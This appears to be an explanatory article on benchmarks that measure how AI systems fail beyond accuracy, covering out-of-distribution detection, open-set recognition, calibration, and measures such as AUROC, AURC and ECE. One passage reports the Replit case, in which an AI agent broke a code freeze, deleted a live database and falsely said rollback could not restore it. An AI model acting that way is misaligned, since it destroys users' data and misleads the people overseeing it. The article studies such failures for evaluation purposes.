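# Testing how AI systems fail in open-world deployment: benchmarks beyond accuracy

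## Why accuracy does not show how a system fails

Accuracy, the share of test cases that a system gets right, is the most common measure of an AI system. It measures only how often the system is wrong. In deployment, a system encounters inputs and conditions that its training did not cover, and some of its outputs will be wrong. Some benchmarks (standard tests with fixed data and scoring rules) measure how the system behaves in these situations: whether it flags an unfamiliar input, declines to answer, fails in the same way each time, or keeps the damage small. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Later work applies the same questions to language models and to agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

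Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but differ in how easily a user can find their errors. Suppose that each sorts photographs into dogs, frogs and birds, and labels 950 of 1,000 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Each also gives every label a confidence score, which should be higher for more trustworthy labels. A user has time to check 100 labels and starts with the lowest scores. The first classifier gave all 50 of its errors very low scores, so the user catches them all and the 900 unchecked labels are correct. The second gave its errors high scores, so the same check finds none of them and 50 wrong labels go into use. Checking 100 labels at random would have caught about five.

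### The closed-world assumption

Developers usually gather labelled photographs from one source, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Every test photograph therefore shows a dog, a frog or a bird, in much the same style as the training photographs. A good score predicts good performance in use only under the closed-world assumption, which is that the photographs in use are in-distribution, meaning they come from that same source.

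Training rests on it too. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, points to empirical risk minimisation, the standard recipe, which adjusts the classifier $f$ until its average penalty on the $n$ training examples is as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The sum covers only the training photographs, so it does not penalise a confident label on a picture of something else. Du notes that models trained this way tend to make overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source from the training data.

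In an open world, a system can encounter inputs, classes or conditions that were absent from both its training and its test data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Benchmarks mostly deal with two kinds of shift.

Under covariate shift, the input changes in appearance or origin, but its correct label is still one that the system has, as with a blurred photograph or a painting of a dog. $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the rule that connects a picture to its label, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the system was never taught. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a raccoon, for which a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds has no correct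 label. Researchers call unknown inputs near-OOD if they are hard to distinguish from the training data and far-OOD if they are easy to distinguish. For this classifier, a raccoon is probably near-OOD and a photograph of a house number far-OOD.

The number that the two classifiers attached to their labels is a confidence score, which ranks outputs from least to most likely to be right. To act on it, the user needs a threshold. The rule in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) is to return the label if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and withhold it otherwise, where $g(x)$ is the confidence score of photograph $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. Withholding the label is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. The photograph might then go to a person.

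With a threshold of 0.7, a person checks the picture if the classifier labels the raccoon "dog" with a score of 0.4. If the score is 0.9, the wrong label goes through. This is a silent failure, a wrong output that the system neither prevents nor flags. A higher threshold stops more silent failures but also withholds more correct labels. Risk-coverage curves plot this trade-off over all thresholds.

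### Preventing failures and detecting them

Jaeger and colleagues describe two ways to reduce silent failures, prevention and detection. Prevention means getting more answers right under changed conditions, which accuracy on the changed data measures. To make the remaining errors detectable, a system must give them lower confidence scores than correct answers, so that a threshold can catch them.

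Both tasks make sense for the blurred dog. Developers can add blurred photographs to the training data, and any remaining errors may still receive low scores. Only detection is possible for the raccoon as long as the list of labels stays fixed.

Methods for preventing failures also rest on assumptions that can fail unnoticed. One standard method gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If blurred photographs are ten times as common in use as in training, each blurred training photograph counts ten times. The method works only if the relationship between pictures and labels has not changed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call that assumption very strong and untestable, since developers have few or no labels from the new conditions. They warn that it could lead to silent failures.

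A benchmark also cannot safely score error detection alone, because some methods for producing confidence scores alter the classifier itself. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot. Its detection score then rises, even though users have more errors to deal with.

### Four things that accuracy leaves out

Accuracy does not measure whether errors come with a warning, whether they recur, how performance degrades as conditions get worse, or how much harm an error does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It calls them predictability, consistency, robustness and safety, where "safety" means only that harm is limited when something goes wrong.

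Accuracy does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents might each complete 80 of 100 tasks. If one fails the same 20 every time, its user learns which tasks to do by hand. If the other fails any task one time in five, a successful trial run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. However, running the second agent several times and comparing the results may expose an error, whereas the first repeats the same wrong answer.

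Degradation is how a system's performance declines as conditions become more difficult. As blur increases, one classifier might lose a little accuracy at each step, while another stays accurate and then suddenly gets much worse. A test on sharp photographs would not reveal this difference. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues list changes as small as reordering the columns a database returns, or having a customer write "end my plan" instead of the test's original "cancel my subscription".

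Accuracy also does not show how much harm a failure causes. In a count of completed tasks, a badly formatted answer and a deleted file each lower the score by one point. Aviation sets a separate limit for the worst kind of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Two failed tasks can differ greatly in the harm they cause, as a case from July 2025 shows. Replit sells a service in which users describe an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying the service and had imposed a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

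The agent's output also included a false statement that Lemkin could not restore the data with a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version. In a 19 July post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack observed that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken a code freeze again.

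Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Reports also include the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of the cause because a language model will produce an explanation when asked, whether or not the explanation is true.

A benchmark of completed tasks would have recorded the deletion as one failure, and might not have recorded the false statement about the rollback. That statement was a silent failure that could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had acted on it. According to Fortune, Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage a mistake can do, but they don't make the agent's code more accurate. The severity of a failure therefore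 depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent, and a test that leaves out the surroundings will miss part of it.

### Where the tests came from

In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues observed that almost all experiments in visual recognition were "closed set", with every test class known at training time. They gave what they described as the first formal statement of open-set recognition, in which a system must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones.

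They explain the raccoon error geometrically. A linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier at the time, treats each photograph as a point in space and finds a plane that separates the dogs from the frogs and birds. It labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", no matter how far it lies from any photograph of a dog, so a raccoon can easily get that label. Scheirer and colleagues added a second plane, so that only points between the two planes were labelled "dog". They placed the planes by balancing ordinary errors against what they called open space risk, which is roughly the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from the training data.

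In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* widened the question from unknown classes to any change of distribution. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to perform well often under new conditions, and wanted some signal when they performed badly. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. They therefore proposed the challenge of training a recogniser on a standard dataset and getting well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech, "if not necessarily good results". A recogniser is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it could meet this challenge while making many mistakes, provided that its confidence fell accordingly.

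Later that year Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, supplied a method simple enough for everyone to compare against. The last step of most neural classifiers is the softmax function, which turns the raw score $z_k$ for each class into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

They took the largest of these probabilities as the confidence score. This score is misleading as a literal probability, partly because the exponential turns small differences in raw scores into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise into a handwritten-digit classifier, the average top probability was 91%. The score was much more useful for ranking answers. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen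 wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Test error | Average confidence of wrong answers | AUROC, correct against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 4.96% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The same score also separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. It did far worse when the unfamiliar data closely resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the score barely separated newspaper words from weblog words, with an AUROC of 61%.

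*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with building tests for it from existing datasets. Their results are old and come from small networks, but in a large comparison in 2022, Jaeger and colleagues still found Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline to be the best method overall. Du was still working on overconfidence in 2025.

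### Whether better accuracy makes the tests redundant

A sceptic could argue that this concern is temporary. If systems become accurate enough, few errors will remain, and there will be little point in studying them. The table gives this argument some support, because the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones better when test error was lower. Perhaps developers who pursue accuracy will also get good failure behaviour without working on it separately.

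High accuracy on a test set does not show how a system handles kinds of input that the set leaves out. A classifier could label every dog, frog and bird in its test set correctly and still call every raccoon a dog. A system that made no errors on any input it met would have nothing to flag, but finding out whether a system is accurate enough for an open world requires testing it on kinds of input it was not built to recognise.

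The errors that do remain also differ in how easily anyone can catch them. The digit classifier made the fewest errors in the table, and those errors carried the highest average confidence, 86%. A user who trusted every answer above 80% would probably have let many of them through. (The three rows compare different tasks, so they cannot show what happens as one classifier improves, and this weakens the sceptic's reading of the table as well.)

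A more accurate system can also do more damage. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and each error costs $10 to repair, the damage is $500. A system that makes only one error in 1,000 tasks does twenty times as much damage if that error costs $10,000. Higher accuracy lowers the expected damage only if the costly errors disappear along with the cheap ones, and an accuracy score doesn't show whether they do. There is some direct evidence that raising accuracy is not enough to make current agents reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

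## How failure behaviour is turned into a score

Most measures of failure behaviour combine a confidence score $g(x)$ for each test case with whether the answer was right or, in some tests, whether the input came from a known class. They do this in different ways, so one system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

For example, two classifiers, A and B, each label ten photographs and get eight right, an accuracy of 80%. When a tester sorts each classifier's answers from most to least confident, A's two errors are in places 9 and 10, while B's are in places 1 and 2.

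### AUROC

AUROC measures ranking and nothing else. For telling known inputs from unknown ones, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(g(x_{\text{known}}) > g(x_{\text{unknown}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(g(x_{\text{known}}) = g(x_{\text{unknown}})\big)$$

for one known and one unknown input drawn at random. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual estimate, which is the share of test pairs that the score puts in the right order, with ties counted as half. For catching errors, right and wrong answers take the place of known and unknown inputs. A's two errors and eight correct answers form 16 pairs, all in the right order, so its AUROC is 100%. B's is 0%.

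In the full name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve plots the true positive rate (the share of unknown inputs that the detector flags) against the false positive rate (the share of known inputs that it flags) over all thresholds. The area under this curve equals the probability above.

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure how hard it is to choose a threshold. If every known input scored 0.51 and every unknown input 0.50, AUROC would be 100%, but the threshold would have to fall within a gap of 0.01, and a slight drift in the scores would make it useless. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the standard measures for taking too little account of the threshold and proposes an alternative, the area under the threshold curve,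 that explicitly penalises poor separation between the two groups of scores.

### False positive rate at 95% true positive rate

A detector in use has a single threshold. To compute the false positive rate at 95% recall, often written FPR@95, the tester sets this threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the positive cases, then reports the share of negative cases that it wrongly counts as positive.

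$$\text{FPR@95} = \text{FPR}(\tau_{95}), \qquad \text{where } \text{TPR}(\tau_{95}) = 0.95$$

Lower scores are better on this measure, and a detector that guesses scores about 95%. The measure tests detectors at one demanding setting, which may not be the one a user wants. The detector that scores best on it usually also scores best on AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on nine types of anomaly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The same detector scored best on both measures for eight of the nine types.

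Papers differ on which class they call "positive", and this changes what FPR@95 measures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat unknown inputs as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark for image classifiers, so their FPR@95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) treat known inputs as positive in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, so their FPR@95 is the share of unknown inputs wrongly accepted as known when the detector accepts 95% of the known ones. They reported cutting this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown pictures from another dataset.

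The two versions can give very different results for the same detector. Suppose 10% of the unknown inputs look so ordinary that they get higher confidence scores than any known input, while the other 90% score lower than any known input. AUROC is 90% under either version. To catch 95% of the unknown inputs, the detector has to flag every known input too, so FPR@95 is 100% under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Under Liang and colleagues' definition it is 10%, because only the ordinary-looking unknowns are accepted as known.

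Papers still differ on whether known or unknown inputs count as positive. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, treats known inputs as positive. *ASAT* (2025) does too, using "false positive" for an unknown input that the system classifies as known, whereas *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* follows the opposite convention. Anyone comparing figures from two papers therefore has to check the definitions first.

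### Base rates, alarms and precision

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common unknown inputs are, because they are calculated from rates that each cover only one class. That makes results easier to compare across test sets, but it hides how many of the alarms will be real, which users need to know.

Suppose 1% of a detector's 10,000 inputs are unknown. It catches 95% of the unknown inputs and raises a false alarm on 20% of the known ones, so its FPR@95 is 20% under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

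| | Unknown inputs | Known inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 7,920 | 7,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 flags are right, or 4.6%. This share is the precision. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unknown, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 83%. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1% for half of its flags to be right when only 1% of inputs are unknown.

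*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images, and the correction reverses the practical conclusion. At a base rate of 1%, an ensemble (a combination of several detectors) would have a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for a single detector, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

False alarms can also be more common in deployment than developers planned. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a low share of unknown inputs as standard in production monitoring. In its experiments, detectors with thresholds set on training data had 1.94 times the intended false positive rate. If the example detector's false positive rate rose by the same factor, from 20% to 39%, its precision would drop to about 2.4%.

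The precision-recall area takes precision into account over all thresholds. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Testers usually compute the area as average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{t} (R_t - R_{t-1})\,P_t$$

Here $P_t$ and $R_t$ are precision and recall at threshold $t$. The measure is high when most of a system's flags are right. If errors count as positive and the tester flags the least confident answers first, A's average precision is 1. B's errors are the ninth and tenth answers flagged, where precision is 1/9 and 2/10, so its average precision is 0.16.

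Random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the share of positive cases in the test set, so the score predicts performance in use only if that share is realistic. The score also depends on which class is treated as positive, and Liang and colleagues report it both ways. When they used the simple softmax baseline to distinguish CIFAR-100 photographs from random noise, one network scored 87.6% with the photographs as positive and 70.1% with the noise as positive.

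Jaeger and colleagues note that average precision with errors as the positive class is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

The area under a curve can hide how a system performs at the threshold someone will actually use. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) plots precision-recall curves for entries to an advertising prediction contest. The entry with the largest area was rarely the best at a given level of recall. Two other entries had equal areas, but one of them did not exceed 50% precision at any threshold.

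### The open-set classification rate curve

A detector can separate known from unknown inputs perfectly while the classifier mislabels every known one. Open-set recognition requires both jobs, so Dhamija and colleagues introduced a curve that shows both, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each threshold $\tau$ it plots two rates:

$$\text{CCR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the right label and } g(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

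$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } g(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

CCR stands for correct classification rate. A false positive is an unknown input that the system labels as a known class. In *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019), for example, it is a disease missing from the training data that the classifier labels as one it was trained on. At the lowest threshold, the system accepts everything, and CCR equals ordinary accuracy. As the threshold rises, both CCR and the false positive rate fall. A good system keeps CCR high while the false positive rate drops towards zero.

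Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They trained another version with Latin letters as examples of things to reject. The table gives the share of digits that each version accepted and labelled correctly.

| Unknown characters accepted | Trained on digits only | Trained with letters to reject |
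|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.8% | 96.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 91.1% |

The two versions would look similar if a user could tolerate one wrong acceptance in ten, but the version trained only on digits is nearly useless if the limit is one in a hundred. Researchers usually draw the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale to make these low rates visible.

How far the curve extends to the left depends on the test set and on the scores. One of Dhamija and colleagues' tests had only 4,500 unknown images, too few to give a result at a rate of one false positive in 10,000. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that some methods give many inputs a score that rounds to exactly 1, so no threshold can separate those inputs. For these methods, the curve stops early and the area under it cannot be computed properly.

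Rounding affects other ranking measures too. Jaeger and colleagues found that computing a CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers raised its AUROC for detecting its errors from 86% to 95%. The classifier was the same, but fewer of its scores were tied.

Researchers often still want a single number. *OpenAUC* (2022) describes how earlier work estimated the area under the OSCR curve, and *COSTARR* (2025) still reports this area, alongside accuracy at a chosen operating point. The area averages over all false positive rates, including rates that no user would accept. A user who has a maximum acceptable false positive rate can instead read the CCR at that rate, as *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* does.

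### The risk-coverage curve

OSCR needs test inputs from unknown classes. The risk-coverage curve needs only right and wrong answers, whatever caused the errors.

Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $N$ is the number of inputs, then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

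where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that selective risk can use other penalties in place of $e_i$. That is useful when some mistakes cost more than others, or when one class is much more common than the rest.

To draw the curve, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester accepts only the first answer, then the first two, the first three and so on, and plots the error rate among the accepted answers each time. At the last point, every answer is accepted, so the error rate is the ordinary one, 20% for both A and B.

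| Answers accepted | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalised risk, A | Generalised risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
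| **Average** | **0.031** | **0.486** | **0.03** | **0.19** |

A user of classifier A can accept eight of the ten answers without accepting any errors. With classifier B, the user accepts at least one error at every threshold that lets any answer through.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, 0.031 for A and 0.486 for B. A system gets a lower, better AURC both by making fewer errors and by ranking the remaining ones low. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended it as the main score for failure detection, and they also used it in their large comparison of methods.

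The result depends on how it is computed. Jaeger and colleagues' code joins the points with straight lines instead of averaging them, which gives 0.021 for A and 0.426 for B. They also found faults in two earlier programs. One put answers with tied scores in an arbitrary order, and the other let the curve drop to zero at the low-coverage end, which favoured methods that gave many answers the same top score. The choice between averaging and straight lines matters much less with thousands of test cases than with ten, but ties can still matter.

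### Why AURC overweights a few confident errors

Selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers. When a system has accepted only one answer, a single error produces a risk of 100%, and that error continues to count at every later step. An error in place $t$ adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

to AURC. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.01. Moving an error from first to second place improves AURC by 0.1, nine times as much as moving one from ninth to tenth, although each move corrects the order of a single pair.

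AURC can give a better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. Suppose two classifiers each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. Classifier C has errors in places 1 and 10, and classifier D has errors in places 4, 5 and 6. C is more accurate (80% against 70%) and ranks its errors better (an AUROC of 50% against 43%). Yet D has the better AURC (0.259 against 0.303, where lower is better), because C's most confident prediction is wrong and that error raises the error rate at every coverage level.

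Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, identified this fault. Jaeger was among the authors, so the criticism came partly from people who had recommended AURC. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones:

$$\text{generalised risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

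Generalised risk is the share of all inputs that end in a silent failure. Its average over coverage is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. The last two columns of the table give an AUGRC of 0.03 for A and 0.19 for B, where lower is better. An error in place $t$ now adds $(N-t+1)/N^2$ to the score, so with ten answers, moving an error down one place lowers the score by 0.01. C has a better AUGRC than D, 0.11 against 0.18.

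For right-or-wrong scoring, Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that separates the two ingredients:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Here acc is accuracy, and AUROC measures how well the ranking separates right answers from wrong ones. The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds to the score, and the second is the best score possible at a given accuracy. Improving either accuracy or AUROC lowers the total. The formula gives 0.02 for A and 0.18 for B. The ten-step averages are 0.01 higher, a gap that shrinks as the test set grows. An earlier method tried to isolate ranking by subtracting the best possible AURC from the actual one, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies in which the result still depended on accuracy.

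When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC, because a handful of confident errors, out of 446 errors, had raised the other method's AURC. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC probably penalised that method partly for the dataset's mistakes.

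A user who will accept only the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about confident errors, but can look up the selective risk at that coverage. Traub and colleagues keep selective risk for such cases, for instance to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, but they object to averaging it over every coverage.

### Calibration is separate from ranking

All the measures so far use confidence scores to rank cases. Calibration is how closely the scores themselves match accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

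A system that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. But because every answer has the same score, its AUROC is 50%, and any threshold accepts all of the answers or none. Conversely, dividing all of A's confidence scores by ten would leave its errors ranked last and its AUROC at 100%, but the scores would be far too low to read as probabilities.

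Which property matters depends on how the score is used. To send the least confident 20% of cases to a person, a developer needs only a good ranking and some test data for choosing the threshold. Jaeger and colleagues point out that even a limit such as "at most 5% errors among accepted answers" doesn't require calibration. Decisions that treat the score as a probability do require it. For example, if a check costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $50, checking saves money on average when the chance of error is above 10%. Checking every answer with a confidence below 0.9 is then the right rule only if answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

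Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$. If 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, the gap is 0.1. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, their gap is zero and the ECE is 0.06. Some papers, such as *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022), square the gaps, so their figures are not directly comparable.

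Wide bins can hide errors. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.7 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 0.8 and are right 70% of the time, the gaps cancel and the bin looks perfect. Very narrow bins can hold so few answers that they create errors by chance. For example, ten answers with a confidence of 0.75 can never be exactly 75% right. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warns that such effects can bias the measured error and lead developers to choose the wrong model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared version of the error, the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of cases.

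The number of bins does not always matter much. *Fusion Under Component Failure* reports ECE for two detectors with between 5 and 50 bins. The first detector's ECE stayed between 0.042 and 0.048 and the second's between 0.124 and 0.130, so the first had the lower ECE at every bin count tested.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the probabilities and what turned out to be true:

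$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\,(p_{i,c}-y_{i,c})^2$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the system gives class $c$ for input $i$, and $y_{i,c}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A simpler version uses only the confidence $p$ in the chosen answer and whether that answer was right. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p = q$, so the system cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

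Unlike ECE, the Brier score favours calibrated systems whose confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant-confidence system scores 0.16 on the simpler version. Suppose another system is also right 80% of the time, but has a confidence of 1 on half its answers and 0.6 on the other half. If all the answers in the first half are right and 60% of those in the second half are, its ECE is zero, like the first system's. But it has a better Brier score, 0.12, and an AUROC of 81%.

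The Brier score mixes accuracy, ranking and calibration, so a poor result does not show which one is at fault. Jaeger and colleagues also object that it works only with class probabilities, which rules out many other confidence scores. It also suits unknown classes poorly. If the classes are dogs, frogs and birds, a raccoon has no correct label to compare the probabilities with.

### Choosing a measure

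The table matches each measure to a decision. Tests of language models may also penalise wrong answers, and tests of agents also measure consistency across repeated runs.

| Measure | Decision it informs | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Which confidence score to develop further, before anyone has set a threshold | Accuracy, which AUROC leaves out |
| Precision-recall area | Which detector gives the cleanest alarms across thresholds | Whether the test set has a realistic share of positives |
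| FPR@95 | Which detector to use when it must catch 95% of positive cases | Which class is positive |
| Precision at the expected base rate | Whether staff can handle the alarms | The estimate of the base rate |
| OSCR curve | Where to set the threshold when the system must both label known inputs and reject unknown ones | Whether there are enough unknown test inputs for the target rate |
| Selective risk at a chosen coverage | Whether the answers a system gives at that coverage are safe enough to use | Whether the threshold gives the same coverage in use |
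| AURC | How a new result compares with older published ones | A few confident errors, and differences in code |
| AUGRC | Which combination of classifier and confidence score lets through the fewest silent failures across thresholds | Whether all levels of coverage matter to the user |
| ECE | Whether people can read the confidence as a probability | The bins, and whether the scores also rank errors |
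| Brier score | Which system gives the better probabilities overall | Whether accuracy, ranking or calibration explains the difference |

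## How benchmarks for unknown classes are built

A benchmark for unknown classes needs two sets of test images, one of classes the classifier learned and one of classes it did not. The tester measures how well the classifier's confidence scores separate the two sets. Nobody can collect a fair sample of everything a classifier was never taught, so the builders have to choose which unknown classes to include, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

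In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used OpenOOD v1.5 to compare about 40 detection methods on the same tests. Like most benchmark builders, they took the known classes from existing labelled datasets. The small tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training photographs. The larger ones use ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training photographs, and ImageNet-200, a subset for researchers with less computing power. Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet-1K training set unchanged so that anyone could test an existing classifier without retraining it.

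The builders also have to say what counts as unknown. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one based on probability. Roughly, a source is out-of-distribution if almost all of its data fall in regions where the known data have almost no chance of appearing. In practice, the benchmark goes by labels, so an apple is unknown to a CIFAR-10 classifier and a blurred dog is not. (OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" tests add such altered images to the known set.)

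### Splitting one dataset

The simplest way to get unknown classes is to leave some of a dataset's classes out of training. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes four tests of this type. In one of them, CIFAR-6/4, testers train a classifier on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and test it on all ten. The result depends on which four classes are left out, since a classifier trained on dogs will probably reject cats less reliably than trucks. Testers therefore average the results over five different splits.

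All the images come from the same collection, so a detector cannot pick out the unknown ones by their resolution or style. The drawback is the small number of classes. Few people need a classifier that handles only six, and Zhang and colleagues consider such tests less representative of real use.

In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{test classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

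The target classes are those the system must recognise, which in these tests are the training classes. The test classes include both known and unknown ones. Openness is zero when there are no unknown classes and approaches 100% as their number grows. Some later papers use a simpler formula, one minus the square root of the ratio of training classes to test classes, which gives higher values for the same test.

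| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness, 2013 formula | Openness, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-6/4 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
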